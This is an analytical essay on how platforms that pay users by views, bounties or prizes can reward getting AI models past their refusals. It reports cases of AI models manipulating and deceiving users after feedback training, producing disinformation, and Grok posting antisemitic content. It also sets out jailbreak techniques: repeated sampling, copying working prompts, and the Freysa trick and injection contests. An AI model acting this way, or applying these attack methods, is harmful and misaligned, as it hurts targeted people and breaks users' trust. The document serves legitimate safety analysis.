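# When a deployer's payouts reward misuse of an aligned AI model

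## What does it mean for a deployer to reward misuse?

Some companies that put AI models into public products also pay their users. A social network may share its advertising income with people who post, and an image site may let members offer each other money for pictures. Developers usually train the underlying models to refuse certain requests. If the outputs that earn the most are ones the models should refuse to produce, users have a financial reason to get around that training.

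Misuse here means getting a model to produce what its developer's rules or the law forbid. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind and Jigsaw, defines the word more broadly. It counts any deliberate use of generative AI that may eventually cause harm, as well as attacks on the systems themselves, but excludes accidents and malfunctions. That definition includes conduct that breaks no terms of service. The narrower one suits a discussion of payments better because it gives a fixed standard for judging whether the money leads users to misuse the model.

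### An invented case

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse to write insults about real people. A social platform licenses the chatbot and lets anyone call it into a public thread by typing its name. The platform also pays its users 50 cents for every 1,000 views of their posts. A user posts a photo of a local teacher and asks the chatbot for something cruel about her, but it declines. The user then asks for a toast for her retirement party and gets a mild one. Next, the user asks for the toast that a colleague who hates her would give, and the chatbot writes four nasty lines. The thread draws 200,000 views and earns the user $100. If the user had stopped at the mild toast, the thread might have drawn 2,000 views and earned $1.

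The company that trained the chatbot is the developer. The platform pays it a licence fee but no share of the advertising income, and its reputation could suffer if a newspaper prints the four lines. The platform is the deployer, meaning the organisation that offers the model to the public in a product. It sells advertising next to those 200,000 views and passes some of the proceeds to the user. It may lose advertisers or face scrutiny from a regulator, but these risks are slower to arrive. One company can be both developer and deployer, in which case it bears both kinds of risk and controls both the training and the payments.

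The user gains $100 and some notoriety, but risks having their account suspended. The audience pays nothing and gets a moment's amusement or disgust. Because the platform pays by views, the audience also determines how much the user earns, and a disgusted reader adds as much to the payment as an amused one. The teacher, who has no contract with anyone involved, bears the harm, which the payout formula doesn't take into account.

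AI companies use different terms for a deployer. In the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models, including those behind ChatGPT, should behave, a "developer" is a customer who builds a product on the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls the same party an "operator". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the corresponding document for Claude, states that operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies and, by doing so, take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to the end users of those products, so a user like the one in the example would be breaking the model developer's rules without ever having dealt with that company.

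A deployer can influence a model's output by instructing the model or by paying users. Developers' documents cover instructions at length. Anthropic, for example, lets an operator ask for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing product, as long as the change stays within Anthropic's policies. Payments change what users ask for. The platform in the example may have explicitly told the chatbot never to insult anyone, but the platform's payout rule still encourages users to try to get insults from it.

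### What training does, and what the model cannot see

Behavioral training teaches a model what to help with and what to refuse. The developer writes down the behavior it wants. People, or other models applying the written rules, then grade sample answers, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-graded ones more probable. The resulting behavior is a tendency, because a model usually draws its answers from a range of probable continuations. It can refuse a request once and answer the same request another time, and a small change of wording can shift the odds.

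The rules leave room for argument about what counts as misuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast him. The model should generally comply because users may override its default policy against abuse, unlike the hard rule against helping with bomb-making, which no user or deployer can override. The model therefore has to distinguish a user who wants to be mocked from one who wants a teacher mocked, though the two may phrase their requests almost identically.

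OpenAI also explains why its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, and it can never cover every situation because some rare cases appear only when a model is used at scale. A model may also give the right answers during training for reasons nobody intended, and then behave differently in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert synthesis backed by several governments, takes a similar view of the wider field. According to the summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, the report finds that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. An aligned model, then, usually acts as its developer intends but can still fail.

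The model usually has no information about the money either. OpenAI noted in the 2025 text, which it has since revised, that a model running inside another company's application cannot determine how its messages relate to what the end user does or sees. In its 2026 account of the document, the company wrote more generally that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, which rarely reveals the user's full situation, intent or later use of the output. Unless a deployer writes its payout rules into the model's instructions, a request for a toast looks the same whether or not the person asking expects to earn $100 from the answer.

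Developers know about this handicap and have a partial remedy. Askell and Carlsmith propose an exercise in which the model imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and picks the response that works best across all of them. It should answer if most are curious and the possible harm is small, but if the possible harm is grave enough, it should decline even if only one user in a million intends harm. This is sensible, but it depends on guessing fairly accurately who the 1,000 users are. Paying for the cruel version of an answer would attract people who want that version, and the model's guess would become inaccurate without it having any sign of the change.

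The same document states that the model is "not the only safeguard against misuse" and can rely on Anthropic and operators to have independent safeguards. Many deployers run filters and review complaints. But a deployer whose payouts favor forbidden outputs maintains one of the safeguards while funding attempts to get past them.

### The main payout schemes

A payout scheme is the set of rules by which a deployer pays users, or lets users pay one another, for what they make or achieve. Schemes differ mainly in who funds the payments and what triggers them.

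Under **revenue sharing**, a platform gives users part of its income based on how much attention their posts receive. Everything-PR's *TikTok vs Reels vs Shorts* (2026) puts the rate at $0.40 to $1.00 per 1,000 qualified views on TikTok and $0.03 to $0.10 on YouTube Shorts, while Instagram's Reels pays no share of advertising income. A platform can also allow material without paying for it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' rules, identified six platforms that restrict payment for AI-generated work, and three of them, Medium, Pixiv and Reddit, rule out payment entirely. The platforms' reasons concern quality, originality and ownership more than misuse.

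A **prize pool** is a sum that goes to whoever meets a stated condition first, or best. The deployer, a sponsor or the entrants may fund it. If entrants pay a fee for each attempt, every failure makes the prize larger. Most entrants earn nothing, but the size of the prize attracts them. Companies also reward submissions without offering a single large prize. In September 2026, X began rewarding creators for ideas on how to use its own assistant, according to MediaPost's *X Incentivizes Creators To Share Use Cases For Grok AI Assistant* (2026).

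A **bounty** is an offer, made in advance, to pay for a stated output. Civitai, a large site for AI-generated images and the models that make them, lets its members post bounties for one another. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) describes the process. A member, called a supporter, posts a title, a description and usually some example images, and sets a reward in buzz, the site's virtual currency, which sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Other members submit competing entries, and the supporter rewards one or more of them, or the bounty expires. Members can request finished pictures or a LoRA, a small add-on that extends what an existing image model can generate. Anyone who has the LoRA can keep making pictures with it long after the bounty closes. The supporter, rather than the platform, decides what deserves payment, and does so before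 anyone starts work.

Makers of chatbots can also earn **fees per message**. The clearest example is Poe, an app that the question-and-answer company Quora launched in late 2022 to give people access to many companies' models in one place. Anyone can build a bot on Poe. The simplest type, a prompt bot, is a set of plain-text instructions on top of an existing model and requires no programming. A server bot runs the maker's own code. Poe covers the cost of running the models, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and recommends bots to its users, so a maker needs little more than an idea for a bot that people will want to talk to.

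VentureBeat's *Poe wants to be the app store of conversational AI* described Poe's original plan for paying bot makers, under which a maker received part of the $20 monthly subscription when a bot led someone to sign up, with per-message fees to follow. Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI* put the reward at up to $20 per new subscriber. Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive, argued that a standard scheme was the only practical way to host thousands or millions of bots, since negotiating a contract with each provider would take too much work. He also wanted makers to be able to recover what they spend on training, evaluation and marketing.

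Poe introduced the per-message fee in April 2024. Makers set a price in compute points, Poe's internal currency, and can turn the points users spend into cash, according to *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization* (2024). Poe later let makers vary the price from one message to the next. According to Poe's guide for programmers, *Bot Monetization API*, the bot first reserves an estimated cost from the user's balance, then charges the actual amount after it answers. That amount may depend on the length of the question or answer or on the computing work involved.

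The roles on Poe are less clear-cut than in the invented case. OpenAI or Anthropic may be the developer and Poe the deployer, but the bot's maker comes between Poe and the person chatting. The maker is a user whom Poe pays, but also writes instructions for the model, much as a deployer does. The fee rises with the number or length of messages, whatever they are about. If some people will pay for answers that the standard bots refuse, a maker could earn money by writing instructions that get the model to give those answers. The fee structure is not evidence that makers do this.

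### Paying for misuse, charging for it, and paying to find it

Money can change hands around a misused model in several ways, and public argument tends to run them together.

A deployer rewards misuse when its scheme pays users because of outputs the model should have refused. Sometimes the offer is explicit, as when a member of a bounty site asks for a forbidden image and names a price. The site's software may handle the payment even though its rules prohibit the request. But in the case of the teacher, nobody asked for an insult, and the money came through a formula that counts views.

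Charging for access differs from rewarding misuse because the money goes from the user to the company. A company that sells subscriptions to an image tool profits when some buyers use it to make forbidden pictures, and this may well make it slow to act. But a fee for each image makes every attempt at misuse more expensive, and a flat subscription adds no charge for another attempt. Neither gives an otherwise indifferent person a reason to try, whereas a payout can. A product can also combine charges and payouts, as on Poe, where the person chatting pays and the maker of the bot earns money.

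Companies also pay people to deliberately make their models fail. They invite testers or run bug bounties, and pay for reports of requests that got past the model's refusals. A tester might obtain the same four lines about the same teacher, but sends them to the company, which can fix the weakness, and the teacher never hears of them. The platform in the invented case pays only if the public sees the result, and it pays again each time the trick works. An open contest with a cash prize for breaking a model falls somewhere between the two. Which it resembles more depends on what the organiser does with the winning attempt and whether anyone outside the contest gets hurt.

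### When a payment counts as a reward

A scheme rewards misuse when a user can expect to earn more by getting the model past its rules than by putting the same effort into something the rules allow. Expected earnings must account for failed attempts and the chance of losing the account. A scheme does not reward misuse just because a misuser collects some money. If the mild toast had also earned $100, the platform would have paid the user the same amount but given them no reason to prefer the cruel one. Neither the deployer's intentions nor the scheme's wording affects whether it rewards misuse.

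Whether users respond to such a reward is a separate question, and harder to settle. People insulted teachers before anyone paid them by the view, and a user who wants to be cruel may not notice the $100. To show that a payment caused misuse, one would need to compare what people ask of a model with and without the payment, or before and after a rule change. On X, which pays creators and lets them call its chatbot Grok into public threads, the desire for attention and the desire for money encourage the same behavior, so one cannot tell from a post alone which motivated its author.

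A deployer can easily recognise explicit offers to pay for forbidden outputs and ban them by name. It is harder to tell when a payment that never mentions misuse still rewards it, as in cases like the invented platform, which has an ordinary payout formula and a model that mostly refuses.

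## How can payouts undo a model's training?

A payout scheme can weaken the effect of a model's behavioral training even if nobody changes the model. If a forbidden output is worth money, users try more often to get one, and some attempts succeed. The scheme can also give the deployer a reason to change the model or its instructions, because provocative outputs may draw larger audiences. Extra effort from users is the simpler mechanism because it requires only that the model sometimes fails.

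### When an attempt pays

Some short algebra describes the choice facing a user who cares only about money. Let q be the success rate per attempt, meaning the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. Let V be the value of a success to the user, and c the cost of one attempt. An attempt pays, on average, when

qV > c

A user who attempts misuse spends time, pays any fee per message, risks losing the account and gives up whatever the same effort would have earned within the rules.

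Suppose a model answers 1% of forbidden requests and each attempt costs the user 10 cents. If a success earns $5, an attempt earns 5 cents on average, so the user loses money. If a success earns $20, an attempt earns 20 cents on average, so the user profits even though the model's training hasn't changed. The break-even reward is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate (c/q), which here is $10.

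Each attempt ends in a refusal with probability 1 − q, so n attempts all end in refusals with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a q = 1% chance of success, a user has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A user who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds needs 100 attempts on average, which cost $10. A $20 reward therefore leaves an average profit of $10, though an unlucky user may spend more than $20 before the first success.

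If 300 people try once each, the same formula again gives a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Nearly all of them are refused and may conclude that the model is safe, while the successful attempt gets the views.

Lowering the cost of an attempt has the same effect as raising the reward. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that attackers can automate their attempts and run thousands in parallel. If automation cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth of a cent, the break-even reward in the example would drop from $10 to 10 cents.

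Even if few people work through the inequality before typing an insult, the argument holds as long as more people try, or try for longer, when V goes up. Whether they do is an empirical question, and contests that pay cash for breaking a model provide some counts of attempts.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, also with a 1% success rate, to get a cumulative chance of about 60% after 90 attempts. They warn that the equation may not describe users who adapt as they go, or requests that differ in difficulty.

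Differences in difficulty between requests can greatly change the chance that repeated attempts succeed. Suppose half of all forbidden requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but a user who picks one request at random and repeats it 300 times now has just under a 50% chance of success. Feng and colleagues use a small number of attempts to estimate how success rates vary across requests, then use that variation to predict the success rate over many more attempts. They conclude that tests allowing a single attempt understate the risk, and that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows.

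A user who picks a new request at random for every attempt gets the 95% back, because each attempt again has a 1% chance of success. A user who learns which half of the requests can succeed does even better. Whether the user can switch requests depends on the form of the payout. A bounty pays only for a specified output, so the user may be stuck with a request that never works. Under revenue sharing, any output that attracts an audience earns money, so the user can drop a request that keeps failing and look for an easier one.

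Nguyen and colleagues also tested plain repetition by sending each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model, at a common default setting for randomness. None of the requests had succeeded when sent only once. After 100 tries, an automated grader judged that the model had given at least one usable harmful answer to half of them. The figure was 100% by a cruder check that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, though some of those answers were incoherent or off topic. The model is old and weak by current standards, and picking the worst of 100 answers magnifies any mistakes by the grader. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a model that refuses a request once will keep refusing it.

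Real users also learn something from each refusal about which requests the model will accept, so q tends to rise over a series of attempts by the same person. In the invented case, the user got the insults about the teacher only on the third request. On a public platform, an earlier success can also make a later one more likely if the model reads the whole thread before it replies. xAI found this in its chatbot Grok in July 2025, when instructions to match the tone of a thread led the bot to reinforce existing hateful posts.

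Users can copy a profitable request from someone else, because a public thread typically shows both the request and the answer. The first user may have spent $10 on 100 attempts to find the right wording, but someone who copies it needs only a few. A reward too small to justify the search could therefore easily justify copying. Copying may also reduce V, since later versions of the same joke will probably draw fewer views than the first.

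A copied jailbreak, meaning a request that has gotten a model past its refusals, can also fail. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the randomness of jailbreaks, proposes a strict test that counts a jailbreak as reliable only if it works on every one of k tries. A jailbreak that works with probability p passes with probability p^k, so one that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of working three times in a row. A person paid by the view needs only one success and can ask again after a failure, so they don't need a jailbreak that reliable.

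Developers' fixes push q in the other direction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, tries to block them and tests again. New versions can also help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from expert testers. Publicity helps both sides, because the developer can read the same thread that other users learn a trick from. The number of people who profit from the trick then depends on how long it stays public before the developer blocks it.

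### Why a low failure rate on ordinary users may not last

Developers often report how rarely a model fails in normal use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used automatic labels to count violations. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy.

That figure combines how often people ask for harassment with how often the model supplies it. If one turn in 1,000 asked for harassment and every violation came from such a request, the model would be complying with 8.6% of those requests. If one turn in 100 asked for it, the model would be complying with fewer than 1%. The published rate is consistent with both cases, but the inequality qV > c uses only the success rate on forbidden requests.

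Payouts could change the mixture of requests even if the model stayed the same. If harassment rose from one request in 1,000 to one in 100 after a payout scheme began, the same model would go from 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns to about 86. The scheme would attract people who had no interest in insulting anyone until they could be paid for it, and those who already did it for fun could do more of it. Paid users would also search for the requests on which the model is weakest, which ordinary users find only by accident.

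In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, give two reasons why testing can miss failures that appear after release. Users may send different requests from those in the test, or similar requests in far greater numbers. The paper addresses the second. They estimated the chance that each test request would produce a harmful answer, looked at how the highest chances grew as they added requests, and extended the trend. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

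Their method assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same source. A payout scheme breaks that assumption, and the authors acknowledge that even data from a trial release cannot capture later changes. They also found that much of the risk lies in the few requests most likely to succeed. Profit-seeking users have the most reason to find and share those requests.

OpenAI runs a separate set of deliberately hard tests, and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the company's greater attention to ordinary use, arguing that it matters little if users can coax hateful statements out of a model as long as such outputs are rare in practice. That view is harder to defend on a platform that pays users by the view, where the hard requests could become ordinary traffic, than for a chatbot that people use privately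 for everyday tasks. A deployer planning such payouts should probably give more weight to the hard tests, though they too leave out any new kinds of misuse that paid users will invent.

### When the deployer changes the model

A deployer that earns money from attention may also want a model that attracts more of it. It can train the model further on users' reactions, or try several versions and keep the one that holds users' attention longest. If replies that bend the rules draw more attention, either method will tend to produce more of them, even if no one decides in favor of misuse.

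*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this idea in simulation. Two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. The model wrote two messages about each item. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who commented on both messages and chose a favorite.

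The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked the messages for invented facts and other problems. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

Training with audience comments generally made the messages more popular. After training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in about 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The following table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after this training.

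| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

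The models behaved worse after training in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose 188.6%, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. In one example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article said at least 78. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so winning an audience does not always require more falsehood.

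The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

One test used human readers, and it covered only sales pitches by Llama. The readers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to what the simulation had predicted. This is fair evidence that the persuasive effect carries over to people, but it does not establish that a human audience would have rewarded the same falsehoods. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented facts. The experiment also involved no payments to users and did not test whether the models became easier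 to talk out of a refusal. It offers suggestive evidence about what a deployer might do to a model in pursuit of attention.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training, and at the start it behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. In one scenario, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them. The model learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

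Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation, give them bad advice, and behave normally with everyone else. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent this. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A deployer that trained a model on ratings in this way might therefore damage the model's behavior without the usual checks detecting it. However, the ratings were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that such damage can happen but not how often it does.

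Research from 2026 points to a more basic problem with training on users' reactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes positive human feedback as a flawed proxy for beneficial behavior and notes that models trained on it sometimes pander to the user. *Position* (2026), which argues for chatbots that serve users' well-being, also traces flattery to human feedback. If raters prefer agreement, training makes agreement more likely, even when a user's beliefs are becoming dangerous. The paper cites OpenAI's decisions to withdraw overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare.

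Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that worked during simulated days and learned each night from the attempts that a judge accepted. One version of the judge relied on users' reactions and counted polite thanks after a failure as approval. In three of the five runs with that judge, the model's performance collapsed after it learned from such failures on the first night. In a customer service test where customers could not see whether the model had done its job, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which customers had thanked it. Across 97 two-week runs in a shopping test, models that had learned from more failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). The study measured ordinary competence and did not examine misuse or payment, but it shows that learning from users' reactions can make a model worse even when no user is trying to cheat,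 and a payout scheme would add users who try to.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

A deployer can change a model's behavior without further training by editing its system prompt, the written instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that changing the prompt can alter a model's behavior quickly, without a full update. Good instructions can also make a model safer. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on its own chat site, where the prompt contains safety instructions, than without a system prompt.

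Grok is the clearest public case of new instructions making a model behave worse. Its developer, xAI, was also the parent company of X, so it controlled the model, its instructions and the platform where Grok replied to users. Over the first weekend of July 2025, xAI added public instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was posting antisemitic stereotypes, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users prompted it to write violent rape stories.

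xAI took the bot offline and later gave its own explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quoted it. On that account, the same trained model behaved very differently because of a few sentences of text.

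The company tested parts of the instructions to find which were responsible, and it blamed three in its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). One told Grok to say things as they are and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI wrote that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances "in order to make the response engaging to the user". The line about tone also made it follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused.

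This explanation supports one part of the argument about deployers. According to the company, an instruction to be engaging helped override the model's usual behavior. The damage also appeared within hours, sooner than further training could have caused it.

The motive is much less clear. xAI called the return of the old instructions unintended. If so, nobody chose them that week to raise engagement. Its statement does not establish who first wrote the instructions or why. "Keep it engaging" may reflect a commercial aim, but it is also an ordinary instruction for a chatbot that writes short public replies. The company did not attribute the change to advertising income or to X's payments to creators.

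Other evidence suggests a political aim, at least for the public instructions. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and PolitiFact reported that he had promised for weeks to overhaul it. He had also asked users to send in statements that were politically incorrect but true, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a report by The Verge. The public instructions, added over the weekend, were separate from the older lines that xAI blamed, and the two sets were added about a day apart, according to a later Verge report, *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. A political motive for the public instructions would not establish the motive for the older lines, and only xAI's own tests separate the effects of the two.

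There is better evidence that xAI pursued engagement in other parts of the business. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on former employees and internal documents. It reported that Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talked to the chatbot. xAI loosened its limits on sexual material during the same push for users. The reporters also obtained instructions for Grok's companion characters, one of which was to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions. The investigation makes it more plausible that an interest in engagement shaped Grok's instructions generally, but it does not explain the lines that returned on July 7.

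Users also contributed to the episode. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the goading that NPR described. xAI revised Grok's instructions to try to bring q back down. According to The Decoder, the new instructions told Grok not to engage directly with users who appeared to be trying to manipulate or provoke it.

When a deployer raises the model's failure rate, q, it also raises what users can expect to earn from each attempt. In the earlier example, a $5 reward did not justify an attempt against a model that failed 1% of the time. If new instructions raised the failure rate to 5%, the same reward would bring in an average of 25 cents per attempt against a cost of 10 cents, giving users a reason to probe the model.

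### Would a well-trained model resist at any price?

One objection is that this describes a badly trained model, and that a well-trained one would refuse however much money was at stake. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly says that developers want a model to follow a rule that takes precedence over a user's request, regardless of how valuable the task is. The paper adds that training on human feedback can produce more flexible trade-offs, and recommends measuring directly how a model's choices change as the stakes rise.

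Payouts can undo a model's training even if the model doesn't become more willing to break a rule as the stakes rise, because the user receives the money and the model usually has no information about it. The model in the example is as hard to misuse at $20 as at $5, but attacking it is still profitable at $20.

If each attempt has a fixed chance q above zero of succeeding, some reward is large enough to make an attempt worthwhile, and with enough attempts at least one will almost certainly succeed. Good training still helps, because lowering q raises the reward needed to break even. If q were one in a million and an attempt cost $0.10, the break-even reward would be $100,000, far more than a funny post earns. If automation cut the cost to a tenth of a cent per attempt, the break-even reward would fall to $1,000, which a large prize might exceed.

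It is also hard to show that q is zero. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail at least once in 300 independent tests 95% of the time, so 300 tests without a failure are good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Jones and colleagues found that many requests that models usually refuse still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

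The objection is stronger if the developer is watching and fixing what it finds, so that q falls as attempts accumulate. If q starts at 1% and halves after every ten attempts, the user's chance of ever succeeding is about 18%. If it halves only after every 100 attempts, the chance is about 87%. In general, when q is always below 100%, a user who never gives up can fail forever only if the success rates of all future attempts have a finite sum.

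A user who wants a profit will give up much sooner than that. With a $20 reward and a cost of $0.10, attempts stop paying once q falls to 0.5%. The developer therefore only needs to push q below c/V before too many people copy the trick. Raising c helps in the same way, for example if the developer can penalize users it catches.

A deployer can also cap the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user with ten attempts has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 95% for a user with 300. But a cap leaves each permitted attempt as profitable as before, and it limits the total number of attempts only if the number of users is limited too. A thousand people with ten attempts each would produce about 96 successes if everyone stopped after their first success, and someone who opened 30 accounts would have 300 attempts.

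## What happens when people are paid directly for what a model should refuse?

In November 2024, the makers of an online game called Freysa gave a language model control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to hand the money over. They promised the pot to anyone who could talk the model into releasing it. Since then, several public contests have also paid people to make AI models break rules. Members of the image site Civitai had already been paying each other for pictures and add-ons, including some that the site's rules forbid. In all these cases, payment depends on a stated result, so it is easier to see what people were paid for than on a platform that pays by the view.

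### Freysa's price for each message

The first message to Freysa cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). Seventy percent of every fee went into the pot, which started at $3,000 according to SourcePulse, a site that summarizes software projects. The Decoder reported that the other 30% went to the developer. The makers later gave a different account for The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, in which half of that 30% went back to players and half paid for later rounds. The makers published the game's code and the model's instructions, so players could read the rule they were trying to break.

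A player won after 195 people had sent 482 messages and the pot had reached $47,316. The winning message led the model to treat its function for paying money out as one for taking money in.

The last message cost $449 for a chance at $47,316, so it broke even if its chance of success was about 0.95%. The first message cost $10 for a chance at $3,000, which breaks even at 0.33%. The break-even chance rose slowly because the fee and the prize grew together. Each fee was 0.78% higher than the one before, so all the fees paid so far add up to roughly 1/0.0078, or 128, times the current fee. Seventy percent of that is about 90 times the current fee, so the break-even chance could never rise much above one in 90, or 1.1%.

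The rising fee therefore did little to protect the pot from a skilled attacker. Someone with a 2% chance of success could expect a profit at any point in the game. If nobody had won by the time the fee reached its cap, after nearly 790 messages, the prize would have kept growing while the fee stayed fixed, so attempts with a lower chance of success would have become worthwhile.

Most of the 482 messages were probably bad bets. Only one succeeded, a rate of 0.2%, which is below the break-even chance at every stage. One success gives only a rough estimate, however, and if every message had the same chance, any rate from about 0.005% to 0.8% would be consistent with the result. The size of the pot suggests that players together paid about $63,000 in fees for a prize of $47,000. They may have overrated their chances, enjoyed the game or hoped for a consolation payment, since the rules divided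 the pot among participants if time ran out, with a larger share for the last one. A large prize can evidently attract more attempts than one would predict from average earnings.

In the second round, the makers capped the fee at $20 because, they told The Block, the cost of the first round had scared many people off. A player won $12,920 in much the same way as before. At the $20 cap, an attempt on that prize needed a 0.15% chance of success to break even, about a sixth of the figure at the end of the first round.

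Only the first two rounds tested whether a model would keep to a flat refusal, and players won both. The third paid $20,843 to a player who got the model to say that it loved them. Two more games asked for written submissions. In the fourth "act", in February 2025, more than 1,200 AI stand-ins for the players competed for influence on a private social network, with a prize pool above $200,000, according to Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*.

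None of this was misuse in the ordinary sense, because the deployer wanted players to try and had set the money aside for whoever succeeded. The rule they broke also came from the game's instructions. Developers train models to refuse to help build a bomb or write a cruel post about a real person, but they have no general reason to train models to refuse to transfer funds. Freysa is good evidence that an absolute instruction can fail when people are paid to get around it, but much weaker evidence about refusals that developers have put effort into training.

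### Contests that pay for successful attacks

Larger contests have tested current models on a wider range of rules. They targeted AI agents, which are models that can act through software, for example by reading email or buying things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran online in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, trying to make them leak private data, produce banned material or take forbidden actions. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a given target.

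Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a three-week contest on the same platform, covering 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants could attack an agent only by planting text in something it would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user.

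| | Freysa, first round | 2025 contest | Contest published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 195 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 482 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attempts per person | 2.5 | about 900 | 585 |
| Successes | 1 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $47,316 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per attempt | $98 | 10 cents | 15 cents |

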